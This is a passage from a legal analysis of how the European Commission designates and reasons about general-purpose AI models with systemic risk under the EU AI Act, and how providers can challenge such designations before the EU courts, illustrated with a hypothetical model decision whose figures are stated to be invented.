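- **The Commission rejects the alert.** The panel needs only a suspicion to send one, so a thin alert needs only a short answer. If the alert contains test results, the Commission should explain what is wrong with them or why they don't show equivalence. Courts will rarely enforce this, because the provider has no reason to complain and the panel isn't a legal person that could sue. But the Commission should write the answer with care. If it designates the model a year later, the provider will quote the rejection and ask what has changed.
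- **The Commission goes beyond the alert.** Suppose the panel warns that a model can find and exploit software flaws, and the Commission designates it for its general capabilities and its many business users. The alert supports only the part about software flaws. For the rest the Commission needs its own analysis, and it shouldn't write as if the panel had endorsed the whole decision.
- **The panel advises against designation and the Commission designates.** Here the rule from *Pfizer* applies most fully. If the panel found a model ten points behind the leaders without tools, the Commission can't just reply that it takes a broader view. It could reply that people use such models with tools, that it gave every model the same ones, and that the gap then fell to two points, provided it also reports the number of tasks and the margin of error.

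A provider might also complain that the Commission never consulted the panel, although the AI Act doesn't require it to. *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002) concerned another antibiotic under the same ban. The Court of First Instance held that institutions assessing particularly complex scientific facts may act without the competent committee's opinion only in exceptional circumstances and with adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity, even where legislation makes consultation optional. The Commission could reasonably answer that its own evaluators and the independent experts it appoints provide those guarantees, but asking the panel for a short opinion would be safer.

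If the first opinion is unclear, the Commission can probably ask for another. In *Pharos* (1999), a case about veterinary medicines, the European Court of Justice accepted that the Commission may do so when a case is highly complex and sensitive, even if the legislation doesn't provide for it. When experts disagree, one opinion doesn't necessarily settle the matter. In *Commission of the European Communities v CEVA Santé Animale SA* (2005), a case about residues of the hormone progesterone, the Court faulted a lower court for holding the Commission to one committee's opinion without explaining why the lower court had set aside differing ones.

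Lawyers disagree about how much *Pfizer* constrains institutions in practice, as *Taking Reasoning Seriously* (Paskalev, 2012) describes. Joseph Corkin thought the standard so low that institutions could make most decisions "review-proof" despite inconvenient advice. Damian Chalmers and Elizabeth Fisher thought it too demanding, and Paskalev shares their concern, adding that institutions effectively never departed from their advisers' views again. If the same happened with AI models, the panel would in practice decide on designations, although the Act gives that decision to the Commission. The Commission can reduce this risk by asking the panel how a model compares with the leading ones on particular tests and what harm it could do. The Commission should then decide for itself whether the answers amount to equivalence under Article 51, because that is a legal question.

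### Evidence the provider cannot see

The Commission may have relied on competitors' unpublished results or dangerous test questions that it can't print in the decision.

The closest precedent for handling competitors' secrets is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Landesbank Baden-Württemberg and Single Resolution Board* (2021), which concerned a bank levy. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, collects yearly contributions from banks to a common fund. It sets each bank's share partly by comparing its risk with that of other banks, using confidential data about all of them. The General Court had held that a bank must be able to check the calculation. The Court of Justice disagreed because that would expose the other banks' secrets. It held that the Board must give a bank the method and enough information to understand, in essence, how the Board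 treated it relative to the others.

The Board lost anyway, because an authority may leave out of its reasons only what it really has to keep secret. The Board had sorted banks into "bins" according to their risk indicators, and it could have disclosed the limits of each bin without revealing any one bank's data.

The Commission could likewise give an anonymous range for the scores of competing AI models. It would have to be more careful than the Board, because there are thousands of banks but only a handful of leading models. If it disclosed that four competitors averaged 64 percent on a test, and three of their scores were already public at 61, 63 and 67 percent, anyone could work out that the fourth scored 65. A range of 61 to 67 percent would be nearly as useful to the provider and would keep the fourth score hidden.

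Reasons are harder to give when they rest on security material. In *Kadi II* the European Court of Justice held that an authority cannot rely on secrecy to keep evidence from the judges. The judges first decide whether there is a good reason to keep it from the other party. If there isn't and the authority still refuses to disclose it, they ignore it and judge the decision on what remains. If there is a good reason, they look for a compromise such as a summary, and consider whether the evidence deserves less weight because the other party couldn't answer it.

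An authority is in an even weaker position if it never had the evidence. The Commission had only the UN committee's summary of the case against Kadi. That alone did not infringe his rights, but the judges could not treat an allegation as proved without seeing evidence for it. The Commission would face the same difficulty if a national intelligence agency told it that a model could plan an attack on a power grid but gave no details. It should ask for the evidence or run its own test before relying on the warning.

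The General Court has separate procedures for the two kinds of secret. Article 103 of its Rules of Procedure covers ordinary confidential information, such as a competitor's test results, that the court has ordered a party to produce. The judges first read it without showing it to the other party, check that it is relevant and confidential, and weigh the secrecy against the other party's right to respond. They can then disclose it to that party on conditions, or order a redacted version or a summary. They can't base their judgment on the parts the other party has not seen.

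Article 105 covers material that concerns the security of the EU or its member states, or their international relations. Working instructions for a cyberattack on hospitals would probably qualify, but a benchmark score wouldn't. The Commission may submit such material on its own initiative. If the material is essential to the case, the judges may rely on it, as far as strictly necessary, even though the provider has never seen it. They must take into account that the provider could not comment.

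The Commission has to decide what to withhold before the case reaches court, and the fining rules are of limited help. Article 8(4) of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 allows it in exceptional cases to keep a document even from the company's outside experts, but the test is harm to the party that submitted the document. Disclosing a list of pathogen questions written by the Commission's own evaluators would endanger the public, not the party that submitted it. The exclusion of the Commission's own confidential information in Article 8(5) is a closer analogy.

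In most cases the Commission can describe a test of dangerous capabilities without helping an attacker. For example, it could write that three biologists graded the model on 60 tasks involved in obtaining and growing a dangerous pathogen, that the model completed 41, and that the leading models completed between 38 and 46. It could add that it is withholding the tasks because they would help an attacker. The provider can then question the graders' expertise, the number of tasks and the comparison with other models.

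### A model decision

Tarn 2 is a hypothetical model with 50 billion parameters. Its provider trained it on 20 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb takes 6 × 5 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations, or 60 percent of the compute threshold. The AI Office has tested it against five leading models, giving each model the same tools and one attempt at each task. The table compares the outline of an adequate decision with the outline of one that would probably fail. All the figures are invented.

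| Part | Adequate decision | Decision that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Tarn 2 as released on 4 March 2027, tested in April 2027 | "The Tarn family of models" |
| (a) Parameters | 50 billion, which counts slightly against designation | "A large model" |
| (b) Data | 20 trillion tokens by the provider's count. Neutral | "Vast amounts of data" |
| (c) Compute | 6 × 10^24 operations. No presumption, and some weight against | "Close to the threshold" |
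| (d) Modalities | Text and images in, text out, like the leading models. Little weight | Not mentioned |
| (e) Capabilities | Programming 68% (leaders 66–74%), long autonomous tasks 52% (49–60%), cyberattack tasks 41% (38–47%), science questions 61% (70–78%). Decisive | "Independent experts have confirmed state-of-the-art performance" |
| (f) Business users | 6,200, so the presumption at 10,000 does not apply | "Widely used by businesses" |
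| (g) End-users | 1.9 million registered. Minor weight | "Millions of users" |
| Weighing | Tarn 2 matches the leaders in three of four areas, including those most relevant to cyberattacks. This would justify designation without (f) and (g) | "Having regard to all the criteria, the conditions are met" |
| Risk | The model could help attackers find and exploit flaws in widely used software | "The model may pose serious risks" |
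| Uncertainty | States the margin of error for each test and whether the conclusion survives it | "The results are robust" |
| Undisclosed evidence | Describes the cyberattack tasks by type, number and grading, and explains why the tasks themselves are secret | "Further evidence cannot be disclosed for security reasons" |
| Replies | Answers each main objection with a reason or a new result | "The provider's comments do not alter this conclusion" |
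| Discretion | Explains why the duties in Article 55 are worth imposing on this model | "The Commission is therefore obliged to designate" |

The entry on uncertainty should give each score's margin of error. If the programming test has 500 tasks, the standard error of a 68 percent score is √(0.68 × 0.32 / 500), or about 2.1 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent margin of about four points either way. At the low end, Tarn 2 would score 64 percent, two points behind the weakest of the five leading models, and the Commission can reasonably call that equivalent. If the cyberattack test has only 100 tasks, the margin around 41 percent is nearly ten points. The Commission should admit that the test is too imprecise to rank the models and use it only to support the other tests.

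If the provider objects that the tools aren't part of the model, the Commission could reply that without tools Tarn 2 scored 57 percent on the programming test and the leading models scored 55 to 63 percent, so its relative position hardly changes. If the provider objects that the tasks had leaked into its training data, the Commission could report a second run on 120 tasks written after training ended, in which Tarn 2 scored 65 percent and the leading models scored 63 to 71 percent. That is too few tasks to show much about the ranking, but a model that had memorised the answers would probably have done much worse on new tasks.

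Even with the adequate version, the provider will ask why the Commission gave science less weight than programming. Tarn 2's science score is nine points below that of the lowest-scoring leading model. The reason given in the table is that the harm the Commission identified would occur through software. A court might accept this, but the Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that it chose the tests and their weights before it saw the scores.

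The version on the right could be inadequate even if every factual statement in it were true. It names no competitors, dates or scores, so the provider can't tell whether the comparison was fair, and a judge can't check it. It resembles the copied reasons in the microscope case and the allegation about unnamed firms in Albania. It also makes two legal errors by skipping one of the seven criteria and treating the Commission as obliged to designate. Making it longer wouldn't help unless the Commission added facts, and the adequate version could fit on ten pages.

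The Commission should make few general statements in its reasons, because later providers will hold it to them. Paskalev describes how the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), assessing a genetically modified potato, reasoned that the potato was very unlikely to pass on resistance to certain antibiotics and that those antibiotics were unimportant in medicine. The World Health Organization then classed them as very important. EFSA kept its conclusion by arguing that either reason was enough on its own, and its credibility suffered. If the Commission wrote that tool use is always decisive, it would have to designate many ordinary models or explain why it hadn't. It would do better to explain why tool use was decisive for Tarn 2.

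### What the Commission has to publish

The provider receives the decision, but the public may never see it. The text of Article 52(6) on the European Commission's website requires only a public list of models and doesn't specify what an entry must contain, so a model's name might be enough. By contrast, Article 44 of the DMA requires the Commission to publish its gatekeeper designations, with business secrets removed.

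The Commission can still publish a redacted decision voluntarily, and it should do so for the first few designations. A list of names doesn't show other providers below the compute threshold how the Commission weighs the criteria. A provider that suspects it has been treated more harshly than a competitor would also struggle to show this without the competitor's decision. The table for Tarn 2 would need few redactions, mainly the provider's user numbers and any training details it hasn't made public.

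## Challenging the decision in court

A provider that considers its designation unlawful can ask the General Court to annul it under Article 263 TFEU. It has a little over two months to do so and normally has to comply with the designation until the court rules.

### Which acts a provider can challenge

An applicant can challenge only an act that has binding legal effects and changes the applicant's legal position. The Court of Justice set out this test in 1981 in *IBM v Commission* (case 60/81). IBM had tried to stop a competition case by challenging the Commission's letter opening the procedure and its statement of objections, which sets out the preliminary case against a company. The Court refused to hear the action because both were only preparatory steps. IBM could complain about any defects in them once there was a final decision.

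A designation passes this test because it makes the provider subject to the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act. Qualified alerts and the Commission's preliminary findings don't pass it. A provider that thinks the scientific panel misdescribed its model therefore has to wait for the designation and then show that the mistake affected the Commission's decision to designate.

A provider must obey a Commission decision demanding access to a model for evaluation or risk a fine. By analogy with competition law, it can therefore probably challenge that decision separately from the designation. If it believes the Commission is not allowed to evaluate a model merely to classify it, it should sue over the access decision within that decision's time limit, because a court might reject the objection as too late if the provider first raised it against the designation.

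A company can't sue over an unfavourable finding in a decision that is otherwise in its favour. In *Apple v Commission* (2026), the Commission had not designated iMessage under the DMA, but Apple challenged its finding that iMessage was a type of messaging service the DMA covers. The General Court held that this finding had no binding effect, because the DMA's duties apply only to services listed in the operative part of a designation, which contains the ruling itself. The Commission would also have to make a new assessment of iMessage before designating it.

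Suppose the Commission designates one model and remarks in its reasons that a smaller model from the same provider also has high-impact capabilities. An action challenging that remark would probably be inadmissible. The provider could argue that the remark matters more than the one about iMessage, since the AI Act automatically classifies a model with such capabilities as presenting systemic risk and requires its provider to notify the Commission. But the classification and the duty to notify would follow from the Act and the model's actual capabilities, not from the remark.

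A provider's right to challenge a refusal to reassess its model is less certain. The Commission would argue that the refusal merely confirms the original designation, and an applicant can't reopen an expired time limit by challenging a confirmation. EU case law makes an exception for requests based on new and substantial facts, and a request that meets the conditions of Article 52(5) of the AI Act should normally qualify. The court would then review the refusal, but the provider couldn't use the case to reopen the original designation.

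### Who can sue

The provider can sue because the Commission addresses the designation to it. Member states can sue without showing an interest. Anyone else must show that the designation concerns them directly and individually. Direct concern means that the decision itself changes their legal position and leaves no real discretion to whoever implements it. Individual concern means that the decision affects them because of something that sets them apart from everyone else, much as the addressee is set apart.

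Opera, a browser company, met these conditions when it challenged the Commission's refusal to designate Microsoft's Edge. It argued that the refusal infringed the DMA's designation rules, according to the notice of the action in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Opera Norway v Commission* (2024). The Commission replied that Opera had no right to sue, partly because it had answered a request for information late and incompletely. PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case* (2026) explains why the General Court disagreed. The DMA gives third parties no right to take part in an investigation unless the Commission approaches them, so even Opera's limited answers were enough to count as taking part. The refusal could also substantially harm Opera's market position, because designation would have required Microsoft to show Edge users a list of alternative browsers, which would probably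 have included Opera.

Opera still lost on the substance and had to pay the Commission's and Microsoft's costs.

A rival AI provider would find it harder to establish standing. Designating a competitor's model would raise the competitor's costs, but it wouldn't give the rival anything comparable to a place on a list shown to millions of users. The rival would need evidence that the refusal to designate substantially affected its own position, such as customers lost to a model whose provider avoided the cost of complying with Article 55. State aid law is similarly strict, according to Lexxion's *Who Can Challenge a Commission Decision Authorising State Aid*. A competitor that disputes the merits of a decision must show that the decision substantially affects its market position, and being an interested party is not enough.

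Downstream developers, the companies that build products on a model, would usually meet neither condition. If a provider responded to designation by withdrawing its model from the EU, a company that used the model in hospital software might lose its main product. But the provider would have chosen to withdraw it, and thousands of other companies might be in the same position. A downstream developer can complain to the Commission that a provider has infringed the AI Act, and if the complaint leads to fining proceedings, it can comment before the Commission closes them. Neither right covers disputes about classification.

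Campaign groups can rarely sue, but they may intervene to support one side if they have an interest in the result. ARTICLE 19 did so in Stripchat's case, while Free Software Foundation Europe and the Coalition for App Fairness supported the Commission against Apple. An intervener can add arguments and information but must seek the same result as the party it supports. If the provider doesn't sue over a designation, or nobody with standing sues over a refusal, a campaign group has no case to join.

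### Two months and ten days

Article 263 gives an applicant two months from notification to bring an action, and the General Court's rules add ten days for distance, wherever the applicant is based. If the provider received the designation on 1 March 2027, the two months would end on 1 May and the extra ten days at the end of 11 May, Luxembourg time. Although 1 May is a Saturday and a public holiday, the deadline would not move, because a weekend or holiday matters only if the whole period ends on one.

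If the provider received the designation on Friday 5 March, the period would end on Saturday 15 May. The deadline would move to Tuesday 18 May, the next working day, because Whit Monday is a court holiday.

Large companies tend to use all the time they have to sue. Amazon challenged a decision of 25 April 2023 on 5 July, the last possible day if it received the decision on the day the Commission adopted it. ByteDance challenged its gatekeeper designation of 5 September 2023 on 16 November, also the last possible day if it received the decision on 6 September, when Apple received its own.

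For a third party, the time limit for challenging the decision starts when the decision is published or, if the Commission doesn't publish it, on the day the third party learns of it. A third party that knows only that a decision exists must ask for the text within a reasonable time. A competitor that sees a model's name on the Commission's public list should therefore ask the Commission for the text immediately.

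A provider that misses the deadline can usually no longer dispute the designation, even if the Commission later fines it for breaching Article 55. The Court of Justice took this approach in *TWD* (1994), in which a textile company missed the deadline for challenging a state aid decision and later contested it in a national court. Exceptions for unforeseeable circumstances and excusable mistakes are very narrow, so a provider still negotiating with the AI Office in the tenth week should file anyway. It can withdraw the action if the talks succeed.

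### The grounds of annulment

Article 263 lists four grounds on which the court can annul a designation.

- **Lack of competence.** The wrong body took the decision, for example if an AI Office official signed it without authority from the Commission.
- **Infringement of an essential procedural requirement.** The usual examples are inadequate reasons and a defective hearing.
- **Infringement of the Treaties or of any rule of law relating to their application.** This covers most substantive complaints, including a misreading of Article 51, a skipped criterion in Annex XIII, a factual mistake, unequal treatment and a manifest error of assessment.
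- **Misuse of powers.** The Commission used the power for a purpose other than the one for which it exists, such as gaining leverage over a provider in a trade dispute. Applicants rarely prove this, because they need objective and consistent evidence of the real purpose.

The provider has to set out its arguments, known as pleas, in the application itself. Opera criticised the reliability of the Commission's usage data only when it replied to Microsoft's intervention, and PPC Land reports that the judges rejected the criticism as too late. The judges can decide on their own initiative to consider whether the Commission lacked competence or gave inadequate reasons, but relying on them to do so would be risky.

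A provider that wants a quick judgment may do better with fewer pleas. According to the General Court of the European Union, when ByteDance asked for an expedited procedure, it filed a shorter application and dropped some of its pleas on condition that the court granted the request. An AI provider could similarly keep a strong complaint about the comparison with leading models and drop weaker ones about the number of registered users.

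### Arguing that the AI Act itself is unlawful

A provider usually can't challenge the AI Act directly, and the time limit for doing so expired in 2024. But a provider that challenges its designation in court can argue under Article 277 TFEU that the rule behind the decision is unlawful. If the court agrees, it disregards the rule in that case and annuls the designation to the extent that it depends on the rule. The rule formally stays in force, though the Commission could hardly keep applying it.

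The provider can use this plea to challenge Article 51(1)(b) or Annex XIII, because the designation is based on them. It might argue, for example, that the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which have no weights or score, are too vague for a company to predict whether its model will be designated. The Commission would answer that legislators can't write a fixed test for a technology that changes every few months, and that its duty to give reasons limits its discretion.

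A plea that Article 55 is unlawful would face a serious obstacle. When Apple challenged its designation under the DMA, it also contested a rule that requires gatekeepers to let other companies' products work with their operating systems. The General Court refused to consider whether that rule was lawful, because the Commission had based the designation on a different article. The designation made the rule apply to Apple but did not implement it. By analogy, an AI provider challenging its model's designation couldn't argue in the same action that the duty to test the model or report incidents violates its rights.

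The AI provider could argue that its situation differs from Apple's. The judges noted that Apple could ask the Commission to examine whether its compliance measures were adequate. If the Commission found them insufficient and specified others, Apple could challenge that decision, and with it the underlying rule, without first breaking the law. The AI Act has no equivalent procedure that a provider can start, so the provider would have to wait for a formal request for measures under Article 93 or a fine. This strengthens the argument that refusing to hear the plea would deny effective judicial protection, although the judges might consider it sufficient that the provider can challenge an Article 93 request.

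### When the Commission does nothing

Sometimes the complaint is that the Commission hasn't designated a model. If it has expressly refused, someone with standing can seek annulment of the refusal, as Opera did. Opera had a decision to challenge because the Commission had formally closed a market investigation, but Article 52 of the AI Act doesn't require a decision when the Commission examines a model and drops the matter.

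Article 265 TFEU allows an action against an institution for failure to act. The applicant must first formally call on the institution to act. If the institution hasn't defined its position within two months, the applicant has another two months to sue, again with a ten-day extension for distance. A reply refusing to act normally ends the failure to act, and the applicant must then consider challenging the refusal itself.

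An action for failure to act is unlikely to force a designation. The court can find a failure only if the institution had a duty to act, and under the AI Act the Commission "may" designate a model. In *Star Fruit* (1989), the Court of Justice dismissed a banana trader's attempt to make the Commission take France to court, because the Commission had discretion. Private applicants must also show that the missing act would have been addressed to them or concerned them directly and individually. A campaign group that wants a dangerous model designated would fail on both points. The action would have more scope under the DSA, where designation is mandatory above the user threshold.

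The action is more useful to a provider that has asked for a reassessment and received no answer, because the court can enforce the Commission's duty to take the request into account. Suppose that on 1 December 2027 the provider formally called on the Commission to respond. If the Commission had not responded by 1 February 2028, the provider would have until 11 April to sue. Even if the provider won, the court would only declare that the Commission should have answered, and the Commission could still refuse the request.

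### Suing does not suspend the designation

Under Article 278 TFEU, bringing an action does not suspend the designation, because the EU courts presume that an institution's acts are lawful. The provider must therefore comply with Article 55 while the case is pending. A gatekeeper has six months after designation before its main duties begin, and a very large platform has four months under the DSA. Article 55 contains no such period, though the Commission could set one in the decision.

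A provider that can't wait for the court's judgment has to apply for interim measures in a separate document. The President of the General Court usually decides the application, and the provider must satisfy three conditions.

To have the decision suspended, the provider first needs a prima facie case. This standard is fairly low, since one plea is enough if it raises a serious question that the judge can't settle quickly. The provider must then show urgency, meaning that it would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. Finally, the judge weighs the provider's interest in suspension against the interest in applying the decision immediately.

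Most applications for interim measures fail on urgency. The judges regard financial loss as reparable because a successful applicant can claim damages. Damages are difficult to obtain, since the claimant must prove a sufficiently serious breach of EU law, but that uncertainty doesn't make the loss irreparable. A company can still succeed if the loss would threaten its survival, seriously and permanently reduce its market share, or be impossible to quantify.

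### ByteDance's application

ByteDance asked for a partial suspension before its duties began in March 2024. It wanted to stop the DMA's rules on combining personal data from applying to new products, and to avoid giving the Commission an audited description of how TikTok profiles its users. It also objected to publishing an overview of that description.

The President of the General Court of the European Union rejected the application on 9 February 2024 for lack of urgency, without examining the other two conditions. The President pointed out that the full description would go only to the Commission and the European Data Protection Board, whose staff have to keep business secrets confidential. ByteDance would write the public overview itself and could leave its secrets out. It had also described its confidential information only in abstract terms, without explaining what a competitor could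 do with it.

ByteDance's argument about new products was no stronger. The DMA allowed it to combine personal data if users agreed, and ByteDance had no evidence that most would refuse. It claimed that its loss would be impossible to quantify, but it had submitted an estimate. The court had already granted an expedited procedure, which made it harder to argue that the market would change irreversibly before judgment.

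### Amazon's temporary success

Amazon came closer when it challenged its online store's designation under the DSA. It asked the President to suspend its duties to offer customers recommendations not based on profiling and to publish a searchable archive of advertisements. The archive would show who paid for each advertisement, how long it ran, which groups it targeted and how many people saw it.

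In *Amazon Services Europe v Commission* (2023), the President of the General Court refused to suspend Amazon's duty to let customers switch off personalised recommendations. Customers could decide for themselves whether to do so, and Amazon could explain the disadvantages to them. Amazon had estimated its loss at between $500 million and $3.8 billion, which undermined its claim that the loss was impossible to quantify. It also couldn't rely on harm to independent sellers on its site to show urgency, because urgency concerns only the applicant's own interests. The judge may consider harm to others when weighing the interests for and against suspension.

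The President did suspend publication of the archive, because competitors that had read the confidential information would still know it if Amazon later won. Amazon still had to compile the archive.

The Commission appealed, and the Court of Justice set the suspension aside in *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024) because the President had asked Amazon for more information about confidentiality and relied on its answer without letting the Commission respond. This time the Commission, not the company, had been denied a proper hearing. The Vice-President of the Court of Justice then decided the application himself.

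He accepted that Amazon had a prima facie case and that the harm would be irreparable, since nobody could identify everyone who had read the archive and work out what each had gained. But Amazon lost on the balance of interests. Advertising brought in only 7 percent of its revenue, and publication did not threaten its existence or long-term development. A later annulment would still be useful because Amazon could stop adding new information to the archive. Suspension could delay the DSA's protection for years and treat Amazon differently from other designated platforms.

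Amazon had also asked for 28 days to publish the archive if it lost. The Court of Justice rejected that request because Amazon hadn't first made it to the General Court, so an AI provider should include its fallback requests in its first application. Pornhub and XVideos also failed to get their duty to publish advertising information suspended, according to Peers.

Amazon's prima facie case might be harder to repeat. It rested on the argument that the duty to publish was unlawful, and in March 2024 the courts had not yet settled whether a company could raise that argument against a designation. The General Court has since refused to hear Apple's equivalent argument under the DMA. An AI provider should therefore include at least one serious plea against the designation itself, such as a defective hearing.

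### Keeping a model's secrets from the AI Office

A provider could ask for suspension on the ground that designation would irreversibly expose its training methods and weights to the AI Office. It might well have a prima facie case, because many questions about Article 52(4) remain open. But the ByteDance order would be a serious problem for the provider, because disclosing information to the Commission does not make it public. Officials have a duty of professional secrecy, and outside evaluators must commit to confidentiality and maintain adequate security.

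The harm would also depend on later decisions, because a designation doesn't transfer a model's weights to anyone. The Commission would first have to demand access, and the provider could challenge that demand and seek interim measures against it. A judge would therefore probably reject an application for interim measures against the designation as premature.

An application against the access decision would have a better chance if the Commission wanted to copy the weights to an outside evaluator's computers. If someone stole the weights, the provider might never find out who had them, which resembles the harm that the Court of Justice accepted in Amazon's case. The provider would need specific evidence, such as a security report showing that the evaluator's systems were weaker than the provider's. A general statement that copying is risky would fail, as ByteDance's abstract claims did.

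The provider could argue that the balance of interests differs from that in Amazon's case. Annulment would have allowed Amazon to stop publishing new information, but it would not reverse a theft of the provider's model weights, and the provider couldn't protect that model by withholding the next one. The Commission would reply that a suspension could leave a dangerous model in use without an independent test.

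A judge can avoid choosing between these risks by allowing the evaluation only on the provider's own premises or hardware. The provider should propose this itself, and the Commission should accept if its evaluators can run the same tests there. The provider would then find it very hard to argue that access would cause irreparable harm.

A small provider could try a financial argument instead. A laboratory with €3 million in cash and no profits, for example, might run out of money before judgment if complying with Article 55 cost it €2.5 million a year. It would have to submit its accounts, justify the estimate and show that its shareholders couldn't cover the cost, because the judges consider a company's whole group. It should also ask to suspend only the most expensive duties. A judge is more likely to postpone an external evaluation than to excuse the laboratory from reporting serious incidents.

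### What the court can order

If the action succeeds, the General Court annuls the designation, in whole or in part. It can't designate a model, remove one from the class by its own decision or order the Commission to reach a particular result. Annulment has much the same effect as removal, but the court hasn't decided that the model presents no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate it again.

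The court can annul part of a decision if that part is separable from the rest. In June 2026 the General Court annulled Meta's gatekeeper designation for Marketplace but upheld it for Messenger, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *General Court partially annuls Meta’s designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA*. The Commission hadn't sufficiently established that Marketplace was an important gateway in its own right. If the Commission designated two versions of an AI model in one decision but had tested only the larger one, the court could annul the designation of the smaller one.

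Under Article 264 TFEU, the court can keep an annulled decision in effect for a time, as it did with the bank levy. It might keep an AI model's designation in effect if the Commission had good evidence of danger but failed to explain it properly. Doing so would be harder to justify if the evidence didn't support the designation, because the provider would have to keep complying with duties that should never have applied to it.

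The court has much wider powers over fines than over designations. Article 101(5) of the AI Act gives it unlimited jurisdiction over fines, including those for breaching Article 55, so it can cancel a fine, reduce it, or increase it up to the legal maximum. It can't adjust a designation in the same way, for example by replacing it with a lighter set of duties.

### What the Commission can do after losing

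If the court annuls the designation, Article 266 TFEU requires the Commission to take the measures needed to comply with the judgment. The Commission would have to remove the model from its public list and stop enforcing Article 55 of the AI Act against the provider under the annulled decision. It can adopt a corrected decision, but it must respect the court's reasoning as well as the result.

If the court annuls a designation, the Commission can usually resume the procedure at the point where the error occurred and keep the earlier steps. But if the court held that a model's reach alone can't justify designation, the Commission needs evidence of the model's capabilities, not just better reasons.

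Even correcting a purely procedural error may require new tests. The new designation would normally apply only from its own date, and the Commission would have to compare the model with the most advanced models at that time. A model that matched the leading models when the Commission first decided may be far behind by then. The Commission would then be unable to designate it again, even though the court never found the original assessment wrong.

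The Commission can also correct its decision before judgment. If it accepts the provider's complaint about the hearing, it can withdraw the designation, hold a new hearing and issue a replacement decision. The provider can adapt its pending action to cover the replacement instead of starting a new case. If the Commission expects to lose, correcting the decision early is usually better than defending it, because the comparison with competing models will still be fairly recent.

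### Appeals

Either side can appeal to the Court of Justice within two months and ten days of receiving the General Court's judgment, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on Opera's case, *Digital Markets Act* (2026). The same limit applies to an order on interim measures, as Pinsent Masons notes when discussing ByteDance.

On appeal, a provider could argue that the General Court misunderstood the word "equivalent" in Article 51, or failed to answer one of the provider's pleas. The provider couldn't submit new benchmark results or ask the Court of Justice to prefer its existing results to the Commission's, because that court considers only points of law. The exception is distortion of the evidence, where the General Court plainly misread a document, for example by reading a score of 46 percent as 64.

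If the appeal succeeds, the Court of Justice can decide the case itself or send it back to the General Court. Sometimes both sides appeal. Amazon has appealed against the judgment upholding its DSA designation, and the Commission has cross-appealed, according to Peers.

An appeal doesn't normally suspend the General Court's judgment. If the provider loses and appeals, it still has to comply with the designation. If the Commission loses, the annulment takes effect immediately, and the provider doesn't have to comply with Article 55 while the appeal is pending. The Commission should therefore ask the General Court, before judgment, to keep the designation in effect temporarily if the court annuls it.

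## How closely judges examine a technical assessment

A provider that challenges its designation will often argue that the Commission misjudged what the model can do. The General Court will consider that argument, but it won't evaluate the model itself. On complex technical questions, EU judges look for a manifest error of assessment, so the provider needs evidence that makes the Commission's conclusion implausible. A different conclusion from a second laboratory isn't enough, because competent experts can disagree without either being plainly wrong.

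The Court of Justice made this standard more demanding in 2005, in *Tetra Laval*. Tetra Laval, the leading maker of drinks cartons, had bought Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission prohibited the merger because it expected Tetra to use its strength in cartons to win customers for Sidel's machines. The Court of First Instance annulled the prohibition, and the Commission appealed, arguing that the judges had not respected its discretion.

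The Court of Justice answered that discretion doesn't stop judges from checking how the Commission interpreted its evidence. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, they must ask whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether the Commission considered all the information it needed. They must also ask whether the evidence can support the conclusion. The Commission's evidence against Tetra could not support its conclusion, and Agence Europe (2005) quotes the Court as agreeing with the lower court that it was "insufficient, incomplete, insignificant, inconsistent". For example, the Commission had forecast that plastic bottles would take over much of the market for milk, but only one of the three independent reports it cited contained figures on milk, and that report predicted little growth.

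The Court thought these checks especially necessary because the Commission was predicting how a company would behave after a merger. A designation under Article 52(4) of the AI Act also involves a prediction, because the AI Office can measure what a model does today but can only forecast how people will use it. No court has applied *Tetra Laval* to an AI model, but the EU courts probably would, since they have long used the same checks outside merger law, including in disputes about chemicals.

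### Where the Commission gets no margin

Judges decide for themselves what a statute means. Laguna de Paz's *Judicial Review in European Competition Law* therefore treats errors of law separately from technical questions, on which courts leave the Commission some discretion. The Commission's guidelines on what "general-purpose" means don't bind judges, because the Commission would otherwise be setting the limits of its own power.

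The General Court would decide for itself whether a model that handles no human language, such as the protein model ESM3, can be a general-purpose model, because that is a question of law. How well ESM3 performs a particular task is a technical question, and the Court would accept the Commission's answer unless it was implausible. Applying the word "equivalent" in Article 51(1)(b) involves both kinds of question. Judges would decide whether the comparison is with today's leading models or with those that merely cross the compute threshold. They would be much more reluctant to decide whether a model that completes 52 percent of a set of tasks is equivalent to competitors that complete 49 to 60 percent.

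The Commission also has no margin of discretion over simple facts. A figure for the number of parameters or registered users is either right or wrong, however complicated the assessment that follows. A provider therefore has good reason to present as much of its case as it can as disputes about law or plain facts, and the Commission has the opposite interest. For example, when challenging a designation over a disappointing test result, a provider has a stronger plea if it argues that the Commission misread Article 51 than if it argues that the Commission gave too little weight to the science questions.

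### Acting before the proof is complete

The precautionary principle allows EU institutions to act against a risk while scientists are still uncertain about it. The leading judgment is the Court of First Instance's *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), which concerned an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. The court held that the Council could ban the product even though researchers had not proved that this happened often enough to endanger patients.

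According to the passages Segnana quotes, an institution can act without proving conclusively that a risk is real or how serious the harm would be. But it can't act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture", and the available data must adequately support the fear. The court also rejected zero risk as a standard, since nobody can prove that a product will never do harm.

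In merger cases such as *Tetra Laval*, weak evidence about the future counts against the Commission. Under the precautionary principle applied in *Pfizer*, however, some weakness is acceptable where public health is at stake, because waiting for better evidence could lead to deaths. The standard of evidence for AI designations therefore depends largely on whether the precautionary principle applies to them, and no court has decided that.

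The case against applying the precautionary principle under the AI Act is mainly textual. REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, states in its first article that the principle underpins its provisions, while the AI Act doesn't mention it. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) places the principle's key role in the older EU rules on environmental, health and safety hazards. A provider could add that legislators already took precautions when they wrote Articles 51 and 55, and that the Commission shouldn't add more when it applies them.

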